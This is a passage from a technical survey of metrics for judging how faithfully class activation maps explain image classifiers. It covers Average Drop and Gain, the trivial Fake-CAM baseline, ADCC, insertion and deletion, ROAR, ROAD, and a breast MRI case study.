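Published definitions of these scores differ, sometimes within one research group. Torres Figueroa's slides, *Learning Discriminative Representations to Interpret Image Recognition Models* (2024), divide the gain by 1 − y, as above. Torres Figueroa is an author of the Opti-CAM paper, and *JAFAR* (2025), which introduces a tool for sharpening feature maps, credits the same formula to that paper. But the slides of Sicre, another Opti-CAM author, divide by y (*Visual interpretability*, 2023). The two sets of slides print identical results for one network under the two formulas, so one formula must be wrong. It is probably Sicre's, which also leaves out the division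 by N. Dividing by y would give image B a gain of 37.5% and image C only 5.6%, which reverses their order.

Xplique's *Average Gain*, a page in the manual of an explanation library, also uses 1 − y as the denominator. It recommends converting logits to probabilities first, which the library doesn't do by default. On raw logits, the formula would score a rise from 9 to 10 as 1/(1 − 9), a negative gain.

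The definition of Average Drop also varies between papers. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) prints the masked probability in the denominator, which would turn image A's drop of 25% into 33% and a fall from 0.8 to 0.1 into 700%. This looks like a misprint, since the paper later uses one minus the drop in a formula that needs a positive number. *Multi-Head Explainer* (2025) deliberately uses "Average Drop" for the fall after *removing* the highlighted region, so it tests whether the region is necessary, and a higher value is better. Cai calls that quantity Average Drop in Deletion, which distinguishes it from the usual Average Drop.

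Papers also use different kinds of masks. Most multiply the image by the graded map, so raising the map's values can improve its Average Drop without changing which pixels it ranks highest. For example, taking the square root of every value raises 0.25 to 0.5 and leaves 0 and 1 unchanged, so the network sees a brighter image. *JAFAR* instead uses an all-or-nothing mask, which shows every pixel with a value above zero at full brightness. This removes the dependence on brightness but makes the result depend heavily on which pixels are exactly zero. Score-CAM's weights are never negative, so its maps can be above zero almost everywhere, and an all-or-nothing mask could leave nearly the whole photo visible.

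### Fake-CAM

Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, built a map called Fake-CAM to exploit this weakness. It is 1 everywhere except the top left pixel, which is 0. The map is the same for every image, class and network, so it explains nothing. The zero pixel avoids the division by zero that scaling a constant map would cause.

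(Their written recipe gives each of the N feature maps a weight of 1/N, apart from the corner. Applied to real feature maps, this would produce their average. The scores they report fit a map of ones.)

They ran Fake-CAM and several real methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using six networks. Earlier comparisons had mostly used random samples, which other researchers could not reproduce exactly. The table compares Fake-CAM with Score-CAM, which had the lowest Average Drop of the real methods on every network.

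| Network | Average Drop, Fake-CAM | Average Drop, Score-CAM | Average Increase, Fake-CAM | Average Increase, Score-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.15 | 26.13 | 45.51 | 24.75 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.24 | 12.81 | 45.37 | 40.41 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 8.61 | 47.54 | 46.00 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.36 | 7.20 | 43.98 | 47.93 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 0.34 | 7.20 | 46.70 | 45.70 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 0.26 | 5.37 | 42.43 | 47.70 |

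Fake-CAM scores far better than the real methods on Average Drop for every network. On Average Increase, Score-CAM beats it on ResNet-101 and ResNeXt-101 in Poppi and colleagues' own figures, although their text says Fake-CAM beats the real methods for every network. The result still seriously undermines Average Increase, because a map with no information scores about as well as the best real method.

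Average Drop is nearly perfect because the masked image differs from the original in only one of its 50,176 pixels. Average Increase is high because it counts every rise in the class probability, however small, and blanking one corner pixel raises the probability about as often as it lowers it. The change in probability is roughly the change in the pixel's value times the slope of the probability with respect to that pixel. Both factors can be positive or negative, and neither has much to do with whether the photo shows a dog.

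All six values are somewhat below 50%. Chance can't explain this, because with 50,000 images the random error is only about 0.2 percentage points. Part of the gap may come from ties, which don't count as increases. They can occur when the network is almost certain and the computer rounds both probabilities to the same number. A map that hides nothing therefore gets an Average Increase in the mid-forties, and published values should be compared with that level rather than with zero.

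Testing necessity instead of sufficiency would not expose Fake-CAM. Removing the highlighted pixels would leave only one visible, so the probability would collapse, which counts as an excellent result on this test.

Zhang, Torres and colleagues proposed Average Gain for this reason, and it does give Fake-CAM low scores. In their results, Fake-CAM scores 0.6 on VGG16 and 1.6 on ResNet-50, while Score-CAM scores 15.6 and 26.6. Opti-CAM scores far higher than both, but it chooses its weights to maximise nearly the same quantity that Average Gain measures.

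Average Gain achieves this by rewarding only maps that raise the probability above its value for the full image, and it is doubtful that a faithful map should do so. Suppose a network gives a photo of a dog and a cat 0.6 for "dog", and hiding the cat raises this to 0.95. The map has found the dog, but the network's actual output was 0.6, partly because of the cat. Average Gain counts this result as a success, even though the masked image fails the formal definition of sufficiency because its probability is too high.

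The real methods' scores are also hard to compare because they vary between research groups. On ResNet-50, Poppi and colleagues and Zhang, Torres and colleagues both report an Average Drop of 8.6 for Score-CAM, but they report 33.0 and 12.2 for Grad-CAM. The pattern is similar on ResNet-18, where Poppi and colleagues report 12.8 for Score-CAM and 42.9 for Grad-CAM, and Torres Figueroa reports 13.6 and 17.6. Since the Score-CAM figures nearly match, the groups probably scored their maps in much the same way but produced their Grad-CAM maps differently. On VGG16 the scores for both methods differ, with 26.1 against 13.5 for Score-CAM and 66.4 against 14.2 for Grad-CAM. Score-CAM scores better in each case, but its lead on ResNet-18 is 30 points in one source and 4 in the other.

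### ADCC, a combined score

Poppi and colleagues' own remedy was to combine Average Drop with two other measures, called coherency and complexity.

Complexity is the average value of the map over all its pixels, and lower is better. The printed formula is the sum of the values, but the reported percentages only make sense as an average. A map of ones has a complexity of 100%, and a map with a few bright pixels on a black background has a complexity near zero.

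Coherency measures how little the map changes when the method runs again on the masked image. Poppi and colleagues take the Pearson correlation r between the old and new maps and rescale it from [−1, 1] to [0, 1]. If they use the obvious formula, (r + 1)/2, two uncorrelated maps have a coherency of 50%, and Grad-CAM's 69.2% on VGG16 corresponds to a correlation of 0.38.

ADCC is the harmonic mean of coherency, one minus complexity, and one minus Average Drop:

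ADCC = 3 / [1/coherency + 1/(1 − complexity) + 1/(1 − Average Drop)]

For Score-CAM on VGG16, coherency is 93.83%, complexity 20.27% and Average Drop 26.13%. The three terms are therefore 0.9383, 0.7973 and 0.7387, and

3 / (1.0658 + 1.2542 + 1.3537) = 3 / 3.6737 = 0.8166

or 81.66%, the published figure.

Fake-CAM's coherency is perfect, because its map never changes, and its Average Drop is almost perfect. But its complexity is 50,175/50,176, so one minus complexity is 1/50,176. The reciprocal of that term is 50,176, which swamps the other two:

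3 / (1 + 50,176 + 1.0015) ≈ 0.00006

This is 0.006%, which rounds to the 0.01 that Poppi and colleagues report.

The harmonic mean is essential to ADCC because a single term near zero brings the whole score down. An ordinary average of the three terms would give Fake-CAM 66.6% on VGG16, ahead of Grad-CAM's 62.4%. Domeniconi and colleagues still got a high ADCC score with a different trivial map, and they proposed a replacement, ARCC.

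ADCC can be computed for each image and then averaged, or computed once from averages over the whole dataset. Poppi and colleagues define it for a single image, while Cai's definition and the calculation above use dataset averages. The two results can differ a lot. For example, suppose two images have perfect coherency and almost no complexity, but one has a drop of zero and the other a drop of 90%. Their separate scores are 100% and 25%, which average 62.5%. Averaging the drops first gives 45% and an ADCC of 78.6%. Averaging first never gives a lower ADCC, so scoring each image separately will tend to produce worse reported results for the same maps.

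Rescaling the correlation also affects the scores. Domeniconi and colleagues give coherency as the raw correlation. Under that definition, Score-CAM's 81.7% would fall only to 80.0%, but Grad-CAM's 53.5% would fall to about 44%.

### Is a smaller map better?

ADCC includes Complexity to penalize maps that score well on the other two terms by covering too much of the image, and *JAFAR* gives an example of this working well. It compares tools that enlarge a network's feature maps before Grad-CAM uses them. SAPA had the lowest Average Drop (8.5%), but its maps covered 69.6% of the image. LiFT's maps covered only 9.4% and lost 66.9% of the class probability. JAFAR's maps covered 44.1% and lost 17.4%. JAFAR has the highest ADCC at 73.3%, compared with 55.4% for SAPA and 53.0% for LiFT. This ranking seems fair because SAPA's maps show too much of the image and LiFT's show too little.

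Complexity is a questionable standard of faithfulness. Domeniconi and colleagues point out that a completely black map has the best possible complexity, and *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024) similarly objects that a map with few highlighted pixels isn't always the best one. The area a faithful map should cover depends on how much of the image the network used.

In the hospital network of Zech and colleagues, about 36 of 49 cells were each enough to identify the hospital, so the evidence covered most of the image. A map that showed those 36 cells at full brightness and hid the rest would have a complexity of 73%. Even with perfect coherency and no drop, its ADCC could not exceed 52%, which is lower than Grad-CAM's average on VGG16. A map that showed only one of those cells could score close to 100%, although it would leave out the other 35.

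A photo of a plate of carbonara in Poppi and colleagues raises the same problem. On ResNet-50, the masked images from all four methods kept the full class probability, so every drop was zero. Every coherency was also above 95%, so ADCC depended almost entirely on the size of the map.

| Method | Complexity | Coherency | ADCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 18.57 | 97.39 | 92.17 |
| Score-CAM | 34.30 | 98.41 | 84.79 |
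| Grad-CAM++ | 43.43 | 98.55 | 79.31 |
| Smooth Grad-CAM++ | 58.80 | 95.63 | 67.07 |

Grad-CAM's map shows that a small part of the photo was enough for the prediction, but not that the network didn't use the rest of the plate. If the network used the whole plate, one of the larger maps is more faithful. Finding out would take another experiment, such as hiding only the pixels that the larger map highlights and the smaller one doesn't.

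The network may also use the object's surroundings. Zhang, Torres and colleagues scored annotators' boxes around objects in ImageNet photos as if each box were a map. On VGG16, showing only the box gave an Average Drop of 67.2%, while showing only what lay outside it gave 44.0%. They take this as evidence that the network relies on context as well as the object, though the sharp black edges may cause part of the drop. Either way, masking the image with a compact map of the object alone would have removed most of the class probability.

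The complexity term, which penalizes large maps, can decide which method scores higher. On ResNeXt-50, Score-CAM had a far lower Average Drop than Grad-CAM (7.2% against 28.1%) and a higher coherency (98.0% against 82.7%). But its complexity was also higher (46.9% against 25.6%), so Grad-CAM had the slightly higher ADCC (76.1% against 75.4%). The harmonic mean of the other two terms alone would be 95% for Score-CAM and 77% for Grad-CAM. Poppi and colleagues weight all three terms equally, but the definition of faithfulness doesn't require equal weights.

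Papers also measure size in different ways. *JAFAR* counts the pixels above zero, so a barely visible pixel counts as much as the brightest one. The toy map from the first section, with cells of 1, 0.25, 0 and 0, has a complexity of 31% if we average its values and 50% if we count its cells above zero, so ADCC figures based on the two measures can't be compared.

### Should a map survive its own mask?

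The idea behind coherency is reasonable. If the hidden pixels are irrelevant, hiding them should not change which parts of the image the network relies on, so a second map, computed from the masked image, should look like the first.

But a perfect coherency is not evidence of faithfulness, because any method that ignores its input will score 100%, as Fake-CAM does. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* also notes that meaningless maps with a high coherency are easy to construct, and that ADCC inherits the problem.

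A faithful map can also score below 100% on coherency. In a very simple network where each cell contributes evidence in proportion to its brightness, an image whose four cells contribute 8, 4, 0 and 0 has an exact map of 1, 0.5, 0 and 0. Masking leaves the first cell alone and halves the brightness of the second, so the contributions become 8, 2, 0 and 0, and the exact map becomes 1, 0.25, 0 and 0. Both maps are completely faithful, but their correlation is 0.97, which gives a coherency of 98%, a small penalty in this case. In such a network, masking squares every value in the map, so only a map made entirely of zeros and ones would stay the same.

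Larger changes are possible when the network can reach the same answer in more than one way. If it can recognise a breakwater by either the stones or the waves around them, hiding the waves may make it rely more on the stones without changing the class probability. The second map then correctly shows what the network used on the masked image, which is not the image the first map explains.

Poppi and colleagues' results directly test whether exact maps get higher coherency, because on ResNet-50 Grad-CAM's map is exact before the ReLU and Score-CAM's need not be. Over the 50,000 images, Grad-CAM's coherency was 82.8%, lower than Score-CAM's 98.1%. One plausible reason is that Score-CAM's broad maps follow the strongest feature maps, which tend to survive masking regardless of which class they support.

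On one photo of a breakwater, all four methods kept the full class probability on the masked image. Grad-CAM had the smallest map, with a complexity of 21.5% compared with 38.3% for Score-CAM. Score-CAM still had the higher ADCC, 82.7% to 79.0%, because its coherency was 99.2% and Grad-CAM's was only 65.7%.

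## Scoring a map by removing and restoring pixels

Average Drop can reward a map for covering more of the image. Insertion and deletion avoid this by using only the map's ranking of the pixels. Each step removes or restores the same number of pixels for every map, so a larger or brighter map gains no advantage. *RISE* (2018), which introduced the random-mask method of the same name, proposed the two scores as a test that needs no human judgement. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, trace deletion back to a 2015 test by Samek and colleagues.

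### From a ranking to an area

Deletion works as follows.

1. Sort the pixels from the highest map value to the lowest.
2. Run the network on the full image and record the class probability.
3. Replace the highest-ranked few per cent of pixels with those of a reference image, such as a black one, and record the probability again.
4. Continue down the ranking until none of the original image is left.
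5. Plot the probability against the share of pixels removed and measure the area under the curve.

Insertion starts from the reference image and restores the original pixels, again highest-ranked first. A good map should have a small area under the deletion curve, because the probability falls early, and a large area under the insertion curve, because it recovers early. The two procedures therefore test whether the highest-ranked pixels are necessary (deletion) and sufficient (insertion) for the prediction, using pixel sets of many sizes.

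Here is an invented example with steps of 25%, for an image that the network calls "dog" with a probability of 0.80.

| Share of pixels removed or restored | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability during deletion | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Probability during insertion | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

The trapezoid rule joins the points with straight lines. The area is the width of a step times the sum of all the values, with the first and last counted at half:

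Deletion = 0.25 × (0.40 + 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.06 + 0.01) = 0.218

Insertion = 0.25 × (0.01 + 0.50 + 0.74 + 0.82 + 0.40) = 0.618

The insertion curve passes 0.80 before the end because the last quarter of the pixels held evidence against "dog".

In any ranking, the top 10% of pixels lie inside the top 20%, but the network's evidence may not be nested this way. Suppose a scoreboard alone gives "tennis" a probability of 0.4, a racket or a ball alone gives 0.1, and the racket and ball together give 0.9. The scoreboard is the best single region, but the racket and ball are the best pair, so no ranking can give the best set at both sizes. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) prove in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* that if the best sets are nested, the ranking with the largest insertion area gives the best set of every size.

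### Choices that change the score

The reference image can affect a score more than the choice of method does. In *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, Nieradzik and colleagues averaged scores over 15 combinations of network and dataset. Starting from a blurred copy instead of a black image raised Score-CAM's insertion area from 0.661 to 0.764 and Grad-CAM's from 0.694 to 0.786. Each increase was about three times the gap between the two methods when starting from black. Even the score for a map of random values rose from 0.302 to 0.528, presumably because a blurred photo often still shows the class.

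Every choice of reference image biases the score in some way. Gevaert and colleagues point out that replacing pixels with the mean colour changes little where the image was already close to that colour, just as a black reference changes little on a black dog. Random colours destroy more information but add sharp speckle. Blurring avoids the speckle, though it may leave the information in place. The reference can also favour a method that uses the same one internally. Blur Integrated Gradients, which follows a path from a blurred image to the real one, scored 0.758 on insertion from a blurred image, ahead of Smooth Grad-CAM++ at 0.708. When insertion started from a black image, Smooth Grad-CAM++ was ahead, with 0.598 to 0.521.

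According to Møller and colleagues, *RISE* replaced deleted pixels with zeros and inserted pixels into a blurred image, and they treat this as the standard. The two scores are therefore based on images damaged in different ways. As with Score-CAM's masks, "zero" can mean black or the mean colour.

The area also depends on the step size and the averaging rule. The trapezoid rule gave the deletion area of 0.218 above. A plain average of the five values gives 0.256, and leaving out the unaltered image, as the formula of Gevaert and colleagues does, gives 0.12. With 100 steps, the gap between the trapezoid rule and that formula shrinks from 0.098 to 0.004. This gap depends only on the step width and the two ends of the curve, which are the same for every map of an image, so it can't change the order of methods within one study, but it can easily mislead someone who compares areas from two studies.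 Coarse steps can change the order, because a 25% step hides any difference in how two maps rank the pixels inside it. Møller and colleagues suggest running the network at randomly chosen points on the curve, which gives the right area on average with fewer runs.

Researchers also differ on how much of the curve to measure. Gevaert and colleagues stop after deleting 15% of the pixels, because the images look less and less like photographs after that.

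A method can do very well on pixel-by-pixel deletion by finding the few pixels whose removal most disrupts the network's output, without finding the important regions. IROF, a variant by Rieger and Hansen, therefore divides the image into segments that follow its outlines (Gevaert and colleagues use about 100) and removes whole segments in order of their average map value.

Most papers record the class probability, which barely changes while the network is very confident. In a two-class network whose other logit stays at 0, a fall in the "dog" logit from 12 to 6 removes half the evidence but lowers the probability by less than 0.003. A further fall to 2 lowers the probability to 0.88. Gevaert and colleagues record the logit instead. But logits have no fixed range, so images with large logits dominate an average, and the logit of one class doesn't show whether another class's logit is rising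 towards it. To cover that case, they also count how many pixels must be removed before the top class changes.

The test usually tracks the class the network predicted, since the map explains that prediction. If the network mistakes a cat for a dog, a faithful map for "dog" highlights whatever looked like a dog. Removing those pixels may raise the probability of "cat", so a test that tracks the true class would give the map a lower score. Gevaert and colleagues avoid this problem by testing only correctly classified images, so their results don't show how the maps perform on misclassified ones.

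Ties between pixels are a particular problem for CAMs. A last-layer map often has only 7 by 7 cells for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, so each cell covers 1,024 pixels. Smooth enlargement gives those pixels different values, but their order comes from the interpolation, not the network. The ReLU also sets whole regions to zero, and the software then removes those pixels in the order its sorting routine leaves them, perhaps row by row from the top. Møller and colleagues assume "some deterministic rule" for ties but don't specify it.

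The toy network from the first section shows how much the order of tied pixels can matter. Its map for "dog" is zero in both bottom cells, although the left one holds more evidence against "dog" than the right. Assume that deleting a quarter of the image sets both feature maps to zero in that cell. The "dog" probability starts at 0.62 and falls to 0.08 and then 0.05 as the top cells are deleted. It then rises to 0.27 if the bottom left cell is deleted next, or to 0.12 if the bottom right cell is, and ends at 0.50 either way because two logits of zero split the probability evenly. The same map therefore gets a deletion area of 0.238 in the first case and 0.201 in the second, although a grid of four cells exaggerates the effect. Ties affect Grad-CAM more than Score-CAM, whose maps contain few exact zeros. Breaking ties at random and averaging several runs would remove the dependence on pixel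 position.

### What existing methods score

In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) held these choices constant and recomputed every map under one protocol, on 3,000 ImageNet validation images per network. They scored the probability of the predicted class and used zeros as the reference. The table gives most of their results for existing methods.

| Method | VGG16 insertion | VGG16 deletion | ResNet50 insertion | ResNet50 deletion |
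|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-CAM | 0.486 | 0.101 | 0.554 | 0.145 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.102 | 0.563 | 0.139 |
| LIFT-CAM | 0.483 | 0.097 | 0.554 | 0.141 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.477 | 0.119 | 0.553 | 0.142 |
| RISE | 0.431 | 0.103 | 0.480 | 0.125 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.339 | 0.075 | 0.395 | 0.117 |
| Plain gradients | 0.210 | 0.076 | 0.257 | 0.125 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.098 | 0.039 | 0.154 | 0.065 |

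Score-CAM scores better than Grad-CAM on both insertion and deletion on VGG16, but worse on both on ResNet50, where Grad-CAM's map is exact before the ReLU. Only one of the four gaps is large. In a related test on 500 ImageNet images, Zhang and McMillan's 95% interval for an insertion score on VGG16 was about ±0.025, which implies roughly ±0.01 for 3,000 images. The insertion gap of 0.033 on VGG16 is well outside that range, while the gap of 0.009 on ResNet50 is not. Both methods ran on the same images, so the uncertainty about a gap is probably somewhat smaller. On photos of birds, Grad-CAM scored better on VGG16 as well, with 0.728 for insertion and 0.079 for deletion against Score-CAM's 0.716 and 0.082. These results give little reason to run the network hundreds of extra times per image for Score-CAM.

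Integrated Gradients has by far the best deletion score on both networks and by far the worst insertion score. It computes a value for every input pixel, and its highest values tend to be scattered across the image, while a CAM highlights a few smooth blobs. VGG16's filters cover windows of 3 by 3 pixels. Removing 10% of the pixels at random positions takes at least one pixel from about 61% of the windows (1 − 0.9⁹), while removing the same number as one square block affects only about 11%. Scattered removal therefore disturbs the filters over most of the image, whether or not the missing pixels carried evidence. *Illuminating Salient Contributions in Neuron Activation with Attribution Equilibrium* (2022) likewise reports that scattered noise distorts predictions more than changes confined to one detailed region.

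The same arithmetic explains the poor insertion score. With half the pixels restored at random positions, only 0.5⁹ of the windows, or 0.2%, are complete, so almost no edge or texture reaches the network intact. Restoring half the image as a single block would complete nearly half the windows. Real Integrated Gradients maps are less random than this, but SmoothGrad and plain gradients, which also rank single pixels, show the same pattern of low deletion and insertion scores. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) describes a milder version of the trade-off, in which sharper maps do better on deletion and more spread-out maps do better on insertion.

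A low deletion area alone is therefore weak evidence that a method found what the network used. A high insertion area isn't proof either, because Zhang and McMillan got the highest insertion areas by optimising the insertion curve directly, and the resulting maps were fragmented and misleading.

### Lost evidence or damage

Networks train on ordinary photographs, so an image with a third of its pixels blacked out is out of distribution. When the class probability falls on such an image, the cause may be the missing evidence or the unfamiliar black pixels that replaced it.

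When pixels are removed, most of the drop in a network's score can come from its unfamiliarity with damaged images rather than from the loss of information about the class. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photos with the mean colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 dropped from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on images with the same damage reached 63.53%, so most of the information about the class was still in the images, but the original network could no longer use it.

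A random map is a simple check on a metric because it is made without looking at the network and so should come last. Nieradzik and colleagues found that deletion put the random map last in only 2 of their 15 combinations. Its average deletion area was 0.302, better than Grad-CAM's 0.310 and Score-CAM's 0.337. Insertion put it last in 11 combinations when starting from a black image and 12 when starting from a blurred one. *Making Sense of Dependence* prefers deletion because it starts from the real image, while insertion starts from an arbitrary one. That argument is sensible for the first few steps of the curve, but the results from Nieradzik and colleagues count against using the full deletion area.

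Removing pixels can also add information. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a network that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. With a good map, the test blanks out the object, but the position of the blank still reveals the answer. To measure this leak on real data, they trained a ResNet-18 on only the masks for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photos in ten classes. It reached almost 80% accuracy with the masks from one attribution method, compared with 85% for a network given the full images.

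### ROAR: retraining on damaged images

Hooker and colleagues addressed the first problem by retraining the network on altered images. Their method, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), computes a map for every training and test image and replaces the top-ranked 10% of pixels with the mean colour. It then trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. The procedure repeats at 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. A good map should make accuracy fall fast, since even a network trained on altered images can't recover the information that was removed.

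They first tried it on artificial data with 16 features, four of them informative. With the worst possible ranking, accuracy fell early if they didn't retrain the model, but with retraining it stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones started to disappear. They didn't test any CAMs, but on three photo datasets, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random rankings.

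ROAR takes an enormous amount of computation. Hooker and colleagues built 540 altered datasets, including some that kept the top-ranked pixels instead of removing them, and trained five networks on each, 2,700 in total. Score-CAM would add to the computation before any training began. Its maps for ImageNet's 1.28 million training images would take 36 days on one graphics card at the speed Zhang and colleagues measured in the Group-CAM paper.

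The more basic objection is that the retrained network is not the one the maps explain. Hooker and colleagues reply that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. It is harder to infer from stable accuracy that the original network did not use those pixels. For the network that diagnoses pneumonia from a metal token in the corner of the X-ray, a faithful map leads ROAR to remove the token. The new network learns to use the lungs instead, and accuracy may hardly change, which gives the faithful map a bad score. Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their benchmark for this reason, arguing that it measures which pixels are informative in the data rather than which ones a given model uses. The new network can also learn the shapes of the masks during retraining.

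ROAR is also biased towards blurry maps. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, used photos of 200 bird species to compare two pixel rankings that don't depend on the network. One removes scattered random pixels, and the other removes a single random rectangle of the same total area. The table shows accuracy after retraining.

| Share of pixels removed | 10% | 50% | 90% |
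|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | 75.6% | 71.0% | 62.0% |
| One rectangle | 65.9% | 28.2% | 5.3% |

Under ROAR, a random rectangle scores far better as an explanation than randomly scattered pixels, because a network can learn to guess a missing pixel from its neighbours but can't do the same for a large missing region, such as a head.

Blurring a finished map, without reference to the image or the network, cannot add information about the network. Song and colleagues prove this from the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing a signal cannot increase the information it carries about its source. Yet blurring lowered the retrained accuracy, and so improved the ROAR score, in 76 of 81 comparisons. ROAR's bias toward smooth maps helps CAMs against methods that rank single pixels. In a ROAR test on CIFAR-10, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features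 with Predictive Information* (2021) found Grad-CAM slightly ahead of the paper's own method, and smoothing that method's maps removed the difference. The bias should be smaller between two CAMs from the same layer, because both are already smooth. Song and colleagues got inconclusive results when they blurred Grad-CAM's maps.

### ROAD: filling the gaps

Rong and colleagues tried to make the damage hard to see. Their method, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), fills each removed pixel with a weighted mean of its eight neighbours:

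x = (sum of the 4 direct neighbours)/6 + (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours)/12

If the direct neighbours and the diagonal neighbours each add up to 440, the pixel becomes 73.3 + 36.7 = 110. Where neighbours are missing too, each unknown value depends on others, so the program solves all the equations together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't detect filled pixels by their perfect smoothness. Rong and colleagues trained a small network to detect removed pixels. It made almost no mistakes when they filled the pixels with a fixed colour, and many more when they used this method.

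ROAD removes pixels in two orders. Most-relevant-first is ordinary deletion, and a good map makes the score fall quickly. In least-relevant-first order, a good map keeps the score high for as long as possible. With the same filling, this order produces the same images as insertion, in reverse. The same methods should do well in both orders. The table gives the rank correlations for eight methods on CIFAR-10, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

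| Rankings compared | Fixed colour | Filled from neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Most- and least-relevant-first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most- and least-relevant-first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most-relevant-first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least-relevant-first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

With a fixed colour, one of the four plotted variants of Integrated Gradients ranked best in one removal order and worst in the other. Filling eliminated most such contradictions. It also made retraining almost unnecessary, which cut the time to test one method from 3,903 seconds to 33. But agreement between two tests doesn't show that either is right, and none of the eight methods tested was a CAM.

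Domeniconi and colleagues combine the two orders into one score. They subtract the most-relevant-first probability from the least-relevant-first probability with 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the pixels removed, then average the four differences. If the probabilities are 0.88, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.40 when the least relevant pixels are removed first, and 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 when the most relevant are removed first, the differences are 0.38, 0.55, 0.55 and 0.35, and the score is 0.46. Like insertion and deletion, the score depends only on the ranking of the pixels. In their tests against known answers, it did better than Average Drop.

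ROAD fills in scattered pixels too well. Direct neighbours in CIFAR-10 have a correlation of 0.89, so the mean of the neighbours restores much of a single missing pixel, and the test removes very little information. Pixels inside a large blob have no original neighbours, so the filling produces a smooth smear that does destroy the content. This probably explains why Song and colleagues found the same bias in ROAD as in ROAR, with blurring improving the ROAD score in 78 of 81 comparisons. The smear also doesn't look like part of a natural photograph, so removing a CAM's large blobs still moves the image somewhat out of distribution.

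### Changing every pixel by one unit

Nieradzik and colleagues change each pixel value by one unit on the 0 to 255 scale, which is too little to see, instead of removing pixels. They choose the direction of each change with the fast gradient sign method, a standard way to fool a network. It computes the slope of the network's error with respect to each pixel and moves the pixel in the direction that raises the error. The test starts from the fully altered image, undoes the changes in the order the map gives, and measures the area under the curve of class probability, with a higher area being better.

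The test does very well on the paper's own checks. It ranked the random map last and an edge detector second to last in all 15 combinations. The probability rose or stayed level in 96.7% of steps, compared with 65% to 67% for insertion and deletion. Its rankings also agreed better across networks and datasets, with a Kendall correlation of 0.47 compared with 0.24 for deletion, though insertion from a blurred image was close at 0.43. SmoothGrad came first with 0.562 and plain gradients second with 0.544. Grad-CAM++ scored 0.496, Score-CAM 0.492 and Grad-CAM 0.477.

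The high scores for gradient methods are close to guaranteed by the design. Write gᵢ for the slope of the error at pixel i and ε for the size of the change. For small changes,

error after the change ≈ error before + ε Σ |gᵢ|

so undoing the change at pixel i lowers the error by about ε|gᵢ|. The best possible order is then simply the order of the gradient's size, which is what a plain gradient map shows. The same formula explains the smooth curves, because every undone change lowers the error.

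The test thus stays close to real images, but as a result it measures local sensitivity instead. It misses saturated features, which perturbation-based CAMs are meant to capture, so a low rank here isn't good evidence against them. The small differences among the three CAMs are even weaker evidence, because each method's scores varied by around 0.1 across the 15 combinations.

### A case study in breast MRI

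In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested how much such choices matter in a medical setting. They used 1,022 scans of single breasts, each labelled as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one, and kept 116 for testing. Their network was a vision transformer, which divides each slice of the scan into patches and uses attention to combine information across them. It classified 57% of the test scans correctly. They compared seven explanation methods, including Grad-CAM and HiResCAM but no perturbation-based CAM, and removed patches in steps of 5%.

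They removed patches in four ways. The first two replaced them with "black" or "white", values ten standard deviations below and above the mean, which are outside the range of the test scans. The third used the lowest intensity in the scan itself. The fourth, attention masking, stops the rest of the network from reading a patch, so it needs no replacement value. Convolutional networks have no equivalent. The table shows deletion areas for some of the methods, where lower is better.

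| Order of removal | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the best method beats random order by only 0.009, and HiResCAM does slightly worse than random. With attention masking, the lead is 0.176. An extreme replacement value can therefore hide nearly all the difference between a useful map and a random one. The effect is severe only for black; white patches and the lowest intensity separate the methods fairly well. Poolpol and colleagues nevertheless attribute the effect to fixed replacement values in general.

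They also conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the replacement, but their figures show a weaker dependence for the top two places. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout lead under all four replacements, and the order between them changes by margins well inside the confidence intervals. The share of the curve they counted affected the ranking about as much as the replacement did. Under attention masking, the two methods tied over the full deletion curve, but Gradient Attention Rollout led by 0.110 to 0.117 over the first 30% of removals.

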